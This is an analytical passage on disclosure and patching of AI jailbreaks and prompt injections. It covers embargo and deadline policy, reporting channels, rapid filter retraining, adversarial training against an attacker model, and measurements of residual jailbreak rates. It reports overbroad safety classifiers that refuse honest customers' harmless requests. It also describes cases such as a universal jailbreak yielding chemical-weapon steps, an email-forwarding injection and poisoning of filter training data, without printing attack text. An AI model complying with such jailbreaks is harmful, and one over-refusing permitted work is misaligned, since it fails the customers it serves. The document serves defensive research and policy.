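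The 2026 figures on speed come mostly from security companies and rely on the dates of attacks. Coker reports a talk by Dick O'Brien of Symantec, who said users have less time to patch because attackers are using AI. His example was PHP2Shell, a flaw that became public in October 2026. The first reported attempts to exploit it came 19 minutes later, but Amazon had detected an attempt four days before the disclosure, so at least one attacker was already trying to exploit the flaw. The 19 minutes may therefore show how fast somebody launched a prepared attack, not how fast an AI model wrote one. The same uncertainty applies to the Zero Day Clock, whose average time to exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. Its figure of one minute for 2027 is a forecast.

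Mandiant's figures give little support to the idea that AI caused the earlier fall. Most of the 70-day drop between 2018 and 2025 (58 days) had occurred by 2023, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. That assessment may now be out of date. Poireault reports that Moody's analysts think AI agents can already exploit flaws and compromise systems within days, and that the remaining barriers to fully autonomous attacks, such as high computing costs, are likely to be temporary.

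The harm from faster exploit writing depends on how fast users patch. If an attacker starts work when the patch comes out, AI might cut the time to a working exploit from 22 days to one. With a patching half-life of 87 days, meaning that half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every 87 days, the share still open when the exploit is ready rises from 84% to 99%. The total time that systems are open to a working exploit rises by only about 18%. For an organisation with a half-life of seven days, the share rises from 11% to 91%, and the total exposure rises eightfold. Faster exploits would therefore remove most of the advantage that organisations now get from patching promptly.

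### What carries over to models

When a provider hosts the model, slow patching by users is almost no problem, because a new filter covers every customer at once. The provider still needs time to notice a jailbreak and build a fix. With open-weight models, however, every weakness in a downloaded copy remains unless its user chooses to repair it. RAND's records included 13 similar flaws, which it called "immortal" because the products' vendors had stopped issuing updates.

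Time-to-exploit is a poor measure for hosted AI models. An attacker can compare a patched program with the old version to locate the flaw, but a hosted model's filter stays on the provider's computers, where attackers can only probe it. Once the provider has installed a fix, there are also no unpatched customers left to attack. Jailbreaks of hosted models are therefore nearly always zero-days, and the mean time-to-exploit would be negative for careful and careless providers alike. The main exception is that a jailbreak one provider has blocked may still work on another provider's model, much like a flaw in the shared code that Nappa's team studied. The time from a jailbreak's first use to its fix would be a more useful measure.

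RAND's half-life of five years is almost certainly too long for jailbreaks. A software exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the vendor usually can't see it, but a jailbreak against a hosted model passes through the provider's systems every time it is used. Heavy use should therefore shorten its life, because the provider has more chances to detect it. A provider that retrains a filter may also break jailbreaks it never knew about, just as programmers unknowingly broke 21 of the 207 exploits RAND studied when they revised their code.

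The method behind the half-life can still be applied to jailbreaks. A provider could record when each jailbreak first appeared and when it stopped working, treat those that still work as RAND treated exploits that had not been revealed, and draw a survival curve. The curve would leave out jailbreaks the provider never discovered, which may be the longest-lived. RAND avoided this problem by using the exploit developers' records.

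It is much less clear whether fixing jailbreaks uses up the supply, and the answer affects how much a provider gains from patching. Government testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, which suggests that many remain. Fable 5's testers found none, which suggests that its universal jailbreaks are either few or very hard to find. The evidence from OpenBSD is only mildly encouraging, because its flaws declined slowly even though developers spent years removing them, and nobody removes flaws from a frozen safeguard.

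Better attacker models make depletion harder to achieve because they raise the chance of finding each remaining jailbreak. If the chance of finding each of the program's 1,000 flaws in the earlier example starts at 1% and doubles every year, discoveries rise from 10 in the first year to about 75 in the fourth, even though the vendor fixes every flaw found. Without those fixes, the fourth-year number would be slightly higher, but an AI provider that saw jailbreaks increase each year in the same way might conclude that its patches were useless.

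Models may also get a shorter honeymoon than software does. Clark and colleagues asked whether the effect exists outside software, and there is some reason to doubt that it does for jailbreaks. Attackers reuse techniques from earlier models on each new one, and the UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreak relied on a weakness that was already public. The honeymoon protects an old snapshot even less, because attackers have had longer to learn how it responds.

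## When to tell others about a flaw

Publishing a flaw warns users, who can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, and it presses the vendor to produce a patch. It also helps attackers find the flaw. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, everyone who knows about it keeps quiet for a limited time (an embargo), and the finder publishes when a patch is out or the time is up. In 2026, AI made embargoes on software flaws less useful. For jailbreaks, there is often no agreed procedure.

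### What a deadline does to a vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a vendor that chooses when to release a patch. Delay makes the patch cheaper but increases customers' losses from attacks. The vendor minimises the cost of the patch plus the part of those losses it bears. Because it ignores the rest of the losses, it typically patches later than would be best for vendor and customers together. Setting a date for publishing the flaw can make the vendor patch sooner, because attacks increase after that date and the vendor bears part of the damage.

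A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a patch that takes t days costs the vendor $1,600,000 / t, and customers install it at once. While the flaw is secret, customers lose $1,000 a day on average to attackers who find it for themselves. If it is public and unpatched, they lose $10,000 a day. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. With no deadline, it minimises

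1,600,000 / t + 0.25 × 1,000 × t

and patches on day 80. Counting all of the customers' losses, day 40 would be best.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 80 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Day 40 | Day 40 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 25 | $63,000 | $163,000 | $226,000 |

With the 40-day deadline, the vendor patches on the last permitted day, because each further day would save it less than $1,000 and cost it $2,500. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that the patch and the disclosure sometimes happen at the same time. With the 10-day deadline, the vendor works faster still but misses the deadline, which leaves customers exposed to a publicly known flaw for about 15 days. The total cost is more than twice what it would have been with no deadline.

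Vendors seem to respond to disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. If the chance were 1% a day before disclosure, the median wait for a patch would fall from 69 days to 27. Some of this difference may arise because flaws that become public early may be ones that attackers are already using, which vendors would hurry to fix anyway.

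### Project Zero's deadlines

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, gave a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, the team published details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If the vendor missed it, the team published on day 90, though a vendor that was nearly ready could ask for up to 14 more days. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

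In July 2025, the team also began to announce the affected vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that fixes were being delayed between companies. A chip maker might have a fix ready for months before the phone makers that use its chips passed it on to their customers, and an early notice would prompt those phone makers to ask for it. Willis argued that the notices wouldn't help attackers because they contained no technical details. The security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

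On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor had released a patch. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The extra 30 days were based on the assumption that attackers would need time to work out the flaw from the patch. Silvanovich writes that AI has made this so quick that zero days is now a reasonable, though imperfect, assumption, and that the waiting period gave users a false sense of secrecy.

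The new rule treats early and late patches very differently. The table shows when details become public if a vendor patches on day 47 or on day 83.

| Rule | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | 30 days after the patch | 30 days after the patch |
| 90 days | 43 days after | 7 days after |
| 60 days | 13 days after | 23 days before |
| 30 days | 17 days before | 53 days before |

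Under the 90-day rule, a fast vendor's users get longer than they used to. Under the later rules, many vendors will have to speed up considerably. The list of 2026 reports on Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page gives some idea of how much. Vendors fixed 37 of 46 flaws within 90 days, 32 of 74 within 60 and 18 of 84 within 30, counting in each case only flaws that the team had reported at least that long before the update of 3 November. Five of the six flaws that were overdue and still open were in Google's own Pixel phones or Android. These figures are rough, since the team often reports a batch of similar flaws to one vendor, and no vendor had much reason to aim for 30 days when it was allowed 90. But if vendors didn't speed up, about four flaws in five would become public before they had a fix under a 30-day deadline, as in the 10-day example above.

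Vendors raised this danger when Project Zero consulted them, which is why the limit falls in stages. They also warned that a harsh deadline would make them fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones, and that some companies might stop trying if they had no hope of meeting it.

The policy sets the same deadline for every flaw, regardless of severity. Silvanovich reasons that a flaw's severity affects the harm it can do but not the chance that attackers will find it. This is true, but the best deadline depends on both the harm and the chance of discovery. In the example above, if every daily loss were four times as large, the best day to patch would be day 20 instead of day 40. The stronger reason for a uniform rule is that Project Zero no longer has time to negotiate over each flaw, because it now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

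### Whether a rumour is enough

The August 2026 post *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) takes the case against embargoes further. It describes a flaw in cohttp, software that programs written in the OCaml language use to communicate over the web. Someone found the flaw using Anthropic's Fable 5 and reported it privately. Before examining the fix in detail, Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain OCaml, told an AI agent roughly what type of problem to look for in the affected code. Fable 5 refused, but the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and built a working exploit against a test server in under a minute.

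Madhavapeddy then posted a proposed fix publicly for other programmers to check. About ten minutes later, someone was probing Madhavapeddy's website for the same type of flaw. Reviewing such a fix normally takes a few days, and releasing it within a week or two is usually soon enough. Madhavapeddy concludes that attackers can now find a flaw from just a rumour of it, and that embargoes no longer give defenders extra time.

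The probes came after a public fix, so at most they show that attackers watch public code and react within minutes. Even that is uncertain, because automated scanners have tried this common type of attack on websites for years. Ruling out coincidence would require knowing how often the site received such probes on an ordinary day. The test with DeepSeek is closer to the case of an attacker who has heard only a rumour of a flaw, but Madhavapeddy already knew which code was affected and what type of flaw it had. An attacker who had heard only that "something is wrong with OCaml" would have far more to search.

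Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions, and 7% when it did not. A published description contains much more than a rumour, but the experiment shows how much a good hint could help a weak model. Today's models need less help, and as they get better at finding flaws without hints, rumours add less and secrecy offers less protection.

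The argument has since spread widely. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the post somewhat alarming, and Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, passed on both the post and Willison's comment. Neither added another case of an attack that began with a rumour. Willison did include an account from the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, which had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters of those pointed to something that needed attention. If so many people are searching the same code with AI tools, two of them will find the same flaw more often.

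Other maintainers had reached similar conclusions months earlier. On a security mailing list in April, Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed, and already preferred to release fixes promptly with few details. In May, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in the same discussion that other maintainers flooded with reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. But withholding details doesn't always work. jefftk, in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, describes a developer who quietly fixed a serious flaw in public code, hoping that nobody would notice its importance for a few days. Somebody noticed and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

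These opinions and experiences come from people who handle many reports, so they are stronger evidence than one probe on one website, but they don't measure how often an embargoed flaw leaks or how often somebody else finds it. RAND's records of secret exploits, which end in 2016, imply that outsiders would reveal about 3.5% of flaws within 90 days. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the figure would be 30% for a 90-day embargo and 11% for a 30-day one. On that assumption, it would make sense to shorten embargoes but not to abolish them.

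Embargoes would become pointless only if attackers found flaws as easily without disclosure as with it. In the earlier example, customers would then lose $10,000 a day from the start, and the vendor would patch on day 25 whether or not it had a deadline. Publishing the flaw immediately would add nothing to these losses and would let customers defend themselves. Some open-source projects may already be close to this point, since anyone can search their code. Hosted AI models are further from this point because their weights and filters are not public.

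### Reporting a jailbreak

A person who finds a jailbreak often has nobody to report it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, surveyed the reporting channels that existed in August 2026. Both have tested models for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they know the reporting system well and would benefit from some of the changes they propose.

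They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting. Both companies run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must first accept the researcher, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the jailbreak by unpublished criteria. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without express consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

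Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently from biological ones. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on the company after the US government's intervention over Fable 5 in June. That is plausible, but another reason to be stricter about biology is that nobody can withdraw instructions for making a weapon the way a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found.

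Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

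Researchers also take a legal risk. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most providers' terms of use, and the promises that protect good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Providers face a legal risk too, because a written report could later help prove that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this gives companies a reason not to answer reports, though they have no direct evidence that any company has ignored one for that reason.

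Google argues in its defence that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a programme built for ordinary security flaws doesn't suit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, but making a model resist techniques that nobody has seen yet takes much longer. Even if that takes years, a company can still acknowledge a report and start work on blocking the reported technique.

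Publishing a jailbreak before the flaw is fixed would give it to anyone who wanted to misuse it, so temporary confidentiality makes sense. Permanent confidentiality is harder to justify, because it prevents researchers from telling governments how often safeguards fail or how long fixes take. It also drives some researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that people who won't sign confidentiality agreements often publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, and propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period.

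### Jailbreaks that affect several providers

If a jailbreak works on several providers' models, reporting it to only one provider leaves the others exposed. That provider may block the technique within days, but its agreement with the researcher may forbid warning the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms as ambiguous on this point, so a cautious researcher will probably not warn them. To find out which models are affected, the researcher also has to attack each one, usually without permission.

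Software has the same problem on a larger scale. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) argues that a fully coordinated release is impossible for any flaw in the Linux kernel because so many companies build products on it. The embargo on one such flaw, Dirty Frag, broke in spring 2026. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each company that receives a warning has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five companies and 64% with fifty.

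Only a few companies develop leading hosted models, so they should find it much easier to coordinate than Linux vendors do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to use this agreement more and to publish how much they use it. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them and warn every affected company and relevant government body at the same time. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released a tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

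Some jailbreaks work on only some models, so not every provider needs a warning about each one. In FAR.AI's July tests, combinations of mostly public techniques broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A clearinghouse with permission to test all the major models could check which ones a jailbreak affects and tell only those providers, which would also reduce the opportunities for leaks.

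Warning the developer of an open-weight model can improve the next release, and companies that host the model can add a filter, but neither helps the copies that people have already downloaded. This matters less for ordinary jailbreaks, since users can remove the model's refusals anyway. The main danger in publishing a jailbreak is that the same technique may work on hosted models, and the finder should check for this before publishing.

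Prompt injection is different, because the person running the open-weight model is the victim. Suppose a company uses such a model to read its email, and a researcher discovers text that makes the model forward private messages. The company can't wait for a patch, but if it learns of the danger, it can take away the model's permission to send email. If the researcher kept the flaw secret, the company would remain exposed for as long as it used the model. The researcher should therefore warn users early, telling them what an attacker could do and how to limit the damage, without publishing the text.

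### Choosing a deadline

Ninety days is far too long for a jailbreak that a provider can block on its own servers within days. The provider also doesn't need an equivalent of Project Zero's 30 extra days, since customers have nothing to install. The old seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting is a better starting point. Some fixes will take longer, but two or three weeks should usually be enough for a provider to block a reported technique and test the result. If a jailbreak affects several providers, the period should start on the same day for all of them, and one slow company shouldn't be able to extend it indefinitely.

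What the finder publishes at the deadline matters as much as the date. When Project Zero publishes the details of a software flaw, users and other vendors can check their own systems for it. A hosted model's customers can do very little with the wording of a jailbreak, but attackers can use it to look for a variant that the new filter misses. The finder can put pressure on the provider by publishing that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how long the provider took to respond. The finder can share the full method privately with other providers and trusted researchers.

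A deadline for full publication pressures a vendor to fix a weakness sooner. If nobody knows how to fix it, the deadline makes no sense, because publication adds to the harm without speeding up a fix. Hardware flaws are the nearest precedent, since a company can't easily replace chips it has already sold. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, and Silvanovich says it will continue to make rare exceptions.

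A provider without a fix can still reduce the danger by limiting a capability to approved customers, watching the affected accounts more closely or, at worst, switching the model off. A short deadline for some protective step is therefore still reasonable. After that, the provider could report its progress every month or two to a clearinghouse or government body, which would decide how much to publish. Customers and governments should learn early that the weakness exists. This warning would probably help attackers less than a rumour of a flaw in open-source code does, because attackers can't search a hosted model's filters for the flaw.

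The provider shouldn't decide for itself whether a weakness has no fix, since saying so would release the provider from the stricter deadline. An outside body with access to reports from several companies could check whether a competitor had already fixed the same weakness.

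## Patching a model that is in service

A disclosure deadline can only make a provider act faster. Before a reported jailbreak stops working, the provider has to reproduce it, build a fix, check that the fix doesn't block too many honest customers, and deploy it. Meanwhile, other attackers are looking for new jailbreaks, so customers' protection depends on how quickly the provider repairs the safeguard compared with how quickly attackers break it.

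### From a report to a new filter

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 is one of the few with published dates. The company released the model on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June, when the export controls followed the Amazon researchers' report. The model had found vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and tested weaker models to see how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. Several, including Kimi K2.7 and Opus 4.8, also found the flaws listed in the report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that adds so little to what existing tools can do scores low for capability gain.

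The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, and government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it began passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The patch therefore probably hindered attackers less than it hindered programmers, whose harmless requests it flags more often.

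The model returned nineteen days after the shutdown, but this is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can build a fix. The company also had to wait for the government to lift the export controls on 30 June, and its account includes no dates for the training and testing. The public had at most three days to use the jailbreak, and that period was short only because Anthropic withdrew the whole model.

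Most repairs have to happen while customers are using the model, so the provider must decide which ones are urgent. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to attack power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't commit to a number of hours. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

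Less severe jailbreaks can wait longer for a patch, partly because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets past a classifier may reach only this harmless material. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. The margin burdens honest customers, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them have complained that the safeguards are too broad.

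### What the provider can change

A provider can act against the attacker's account, change the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), update a filter, or retrain the model. Most published response times are for filters, so the other speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Fix | Speed | Variants of the attack it stops | Harm to legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
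| Account ban | Minutes to hours after finding the account | None, since the jailbreak still works from other accounts | Severe for anyone banned by mistake, none for others |
| System prompt | Hours | Some | May make the model more cautious in every conversation |
| Filter rule that matches text patterns | Hours | Close copies | Depends on how common the pattern is in ordinary requests |
| Retrained filter | About a day to several weeks | Many that use the same technique | More false alarms, unless training includes enough harmless examples |
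| Retrained model | Weeks to months | Potentially the most, including some unfamiliar ones | Can make the model refuse too much, or weaken it elsewhere |

Fixes for an attack work well in sequence. A provider can ban the attacker's account within the hour, add a crude filter the same day, replace it with a better one the following week, and include the attack in the next model's training.

Anthropic handled biology in a similar order, although it was preparing for a launch rather than reacting to an attack. It released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and needed several weeks to prepare the narrower one that replaced it in August. According to Anthropic, waiting for the narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the narrower classifier still blocks dual-use work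 in fields such as virology and toxicology.

### Learning a filter from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of retraining a filter from very few examples. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, doubted that anyone could build a safeguard that resists every attack, so they asked whether a provider could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of them.

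The team used six known types of jailbreak against three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, each with an input filter. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks aimed at other harmful requests, a step the team calls proliferation. The defender used these and harmless queries to update the safeguard. The team tested the updated safeguard on new attacks of the same type, on variants the defender had never seen, and on harmless queries from real ChatGPT users.

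Retraining the filter worked best of five methods. With one example of each attack type, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. Rules that match text patterns also did well on attacks of the same type but lost much more of their effect on variants. Adding protective text to each user's message, the closest of the five to changing the system prompt, worked well at first but barely improved with more generated examples.

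Proliferation cut the retrained filter's average ASR across familiar attacks and variants from 12% without any generated examples to about 1.3% with the full 1,000. The retrained filter also added the fewest refusals of harmless queries, though Peng and colleagues suspect that this result makes it look better than it is. The filter had trained on harmless queries from the same collection as the test's, so it had probably learned to recognize them.

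In the experiment, the provider already had a successful attack to work from, and obtaining one is the hardest part of many real cases. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new filter. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that attacks which adapt after each refusal defeated two existing defences. Because a fixed defence does not improve between attempts, the paper proposes one that learns from the attacks it encounters.

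Later systems automate more of the process. The performance of *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) varied by only 0.4% in either direction over repeated updates, which eases the worry that a filter will forget old attacks as it learns new ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak data and research on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. If an attack is equally likely to appear on any day, the average delay before the next update is three and a half days on a weekly schedule and 15 days on a monthly one. The search may never find private attacks.

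The best evidence from a working product comes from the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its staff used to discover each attack, label new examples and retrain the filter by hand. This took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month.

In the new system, staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. Some of the harmless ones closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the filter has to learn the difference in intent instead of blocking a whole topic or style of writing. The system checks the conversations and adjusts the mix to target the current filter's mistakes. For instance, if the filter tends to block harmless messages on the new subject, training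 focuses on correcting that.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The update time appears to be counted from when staff confirm a threat, and attackers may have been using it for weeks by then. Some of the threats were new kinds of harmful content, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. A provider updating a biology filter for a leading model would probably want to test for longer, because wrongly blocking or allowing a request would have worse consequences.

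Training a filter on reported attacks creates a new weakness. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers can slip misleading examples into the training data.

### Training against an automated attacker

Updating a filter does not make the model behind it more robust. To strengthen GPT-5.6 itself, OpenAI trained it on prompt injections generated by GPT-Red, its specialised attacker model. Using a trained attacker matters because a model can memorise a fixed set of attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues, models trained against an attacker that was also learning became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker.

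The team tested whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than the particular attacks it saw in training. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held whole datasets, and all coding by AI agents, out of training for use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one, so what it learned extended beyond its training attacks, though a large share of attacks still succeeded in the worst test. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, which the team says prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

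The largest gain was against attacks in which the user directly tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one hard class of these, which OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. (A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before answering.) The two models are several releases apart, so the gain didn't come from a single update. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 prompt injection competition, after a check showed that the one apparent success was a grading error.

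These results provide much less evidence about jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red was trained less. According to Wallace and colleagues, the same is true of attacks spread over several turns and attacks that use images. GPT-5.6 may also have become better at resisting GPT-Red's style of attack in particular, and a different attacker trained on the same scale might find other weaknesses.

Training of this kind also reaches customers slowly, because each improvement comes only with a new model. Customers who stay on an old snapshot get the new filters but not the new training.

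### The share of time a safeguard is broken

The value of a faster fix depends on how soon attackers find something else. Call any working attack that the provider hasn't yet fixed a break. Suppose that attackers take D days on average to find a new break once the last one is closed, and that each break then works for F days until the fix is in service. Each cycle lasts D + F days, and the safeguard is broken for F of them. The exposure share, the long-run fraction of time during which a working break exists, is therefore

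exposure share = F / (D + F)

The fix time F starts when the break first works, not when somebody reports it. If a break takes 30 days to find and 3 to fix, the model has a working break for 3/33 of the time, or 9%. If better attacker models cut the search to 3 days, that share rises to 50%. Cutting the fix to half a day lowers it to 14%, and returning to 9% would require a fix in about seven hours.

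A model's exposure depends only on the ratio between the time attackers take to find a break and the time the provider takes to fix it. If the time to find a break halves, the provider has to halve its fix time to keep exposure the same. Suppose the time to find a break halves every six months. A provider that starts with a three-day fix would then need an 18-hour fix after one year and a four-and-a-half-hour fix after two. Sangfor's automated process, which takes 16 to 24 hours, would be too slow after about a year.

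The formula assumes that attackers find one break at a time and start looking for the next only when the provider closes it. It also assumes a constant discovery rate and fixes that work completely. But many people search at once and keep searching after one of them succeeds. If they find breaks at random, one every D days on average, and each stays open for F days regardless of the others, the share becomes 1 − e^(−F/D).

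| Time to find a break | Fix time | Share, one break at a time | Share, continuous search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | 9% | 10% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 50% | 63% |
| 3 days | Half a day | 14% | 15% |

The assumption makes little difference when fixes take much less time than discoveries, but the simple formula becomes too optimistic when the two times are close.

Slow detection matters more. Suppose breaks take 30 days to find, and the provider fixes nine out of ten in three days but doesn't notice the tenth for 90 days. The average fix time is then 11.7 days, and the exposure share is 28%, compared with 9% if every fix took three days. A provider that calculates its fix time only from the reports it receives will leave out much of its exposure.

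The breadth of a fix also matters, because it affects how long the attacker's next search takes. If a provider blocks the exact wording of a jailbreak within half a day, and the attacker needs one more day to find a variant, the safeguard is broken a third of the time. If the provider instead takes three days to build a better filter, and attackers then need 30 days to get past it, the safeguard is broken 9% of the time. The slower fix is better here, although the provider should still use the quick one while building it.

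Published search times are short, but they come from experts. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days, though Anthropic evidently didn't count it as universal. A six-hour search and a 20-hour fix would give an exposure share of 77%. That figure is too pessimistic for ordinary attackers, who have less skill and can lose their accounts, and the next jailbreak may take longer to find than the first. But a one-day fix would be too slow against an equally skilled team working without a break.

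### Updates that weaken protection

A new version of a model can also lose protection that the old one had. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later Fable 5.1, a minor new version. An open-weight attacker model tried each of 7,826 harmful requests using both an adaptive search, which revised the attack based on the target's replies, and a single persuasive rewording. A result counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

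| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR of adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| The same, counting only attempts that drew a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR of a single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| The same, counting only attempts that drew a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

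The attack success rate (ASR) halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. Franco separates two possible reasons for these changes, refusal and robustness. A model that often returns nothing will have a low ASR even if it is easy to jailbreak when it does reply. Fable 5 returned nothing to nearly half of the attempts. When it did reply, adaptive search succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search came mostly from not replying. Persuasion, however, worked nearly 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5 even among attempts that drew a reply, which Franco considers a real loss of robustness.

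The overall ASR is the share of attempts that drew a reply multiplied by the share of those replies that were harmful. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the first share rose 1.4-fold and the second 2.2-fold, which together make the threefold increase. The split is imperfect because a polite refusal still counts as a reply. Withholding a reply hinders an attacker as much as a refusal does, but it also affects honest customers. If the provider withholds fewer replies to satisfy them, protection will depend more on how robust the model itself is.

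The size of the increase is uncertain because the attacker changed too. Franco used a newer Qwen model against Fable 5.1 and never ran it against Fable 5, so some of the rise could have come from the improved attacker and would have occurred even with an unchanged safeguard. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped persuasion and adaptive search about equally, whereas the difference in adaptive search was "exactly zero" once silence was excluded. But Franco's own figures show a difference of 2.3 points, and a newer attacker could easily have improved more at persuasion than at searching.

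The child-safety results are a better argument that the model itself changed. The adaptive search succeeded about half as often on these requests against Fable 5.1 (5.49%) as against Fable 5 (10.17%). A stronger attacker wouldn't make a model safer, so the model must have improved in this area. Fable 5 also had the lowest attack success rate however many of the five judges had to agree, while the order of the other two models depended on that number. We can reasonably conclude that Fable 5.1 lost some protection, but not that it lost two-thirds of it. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle how much protection Fable 5.1 lost. Franco also didn't model a production service's filters and monitoring, which would lower all three rates.

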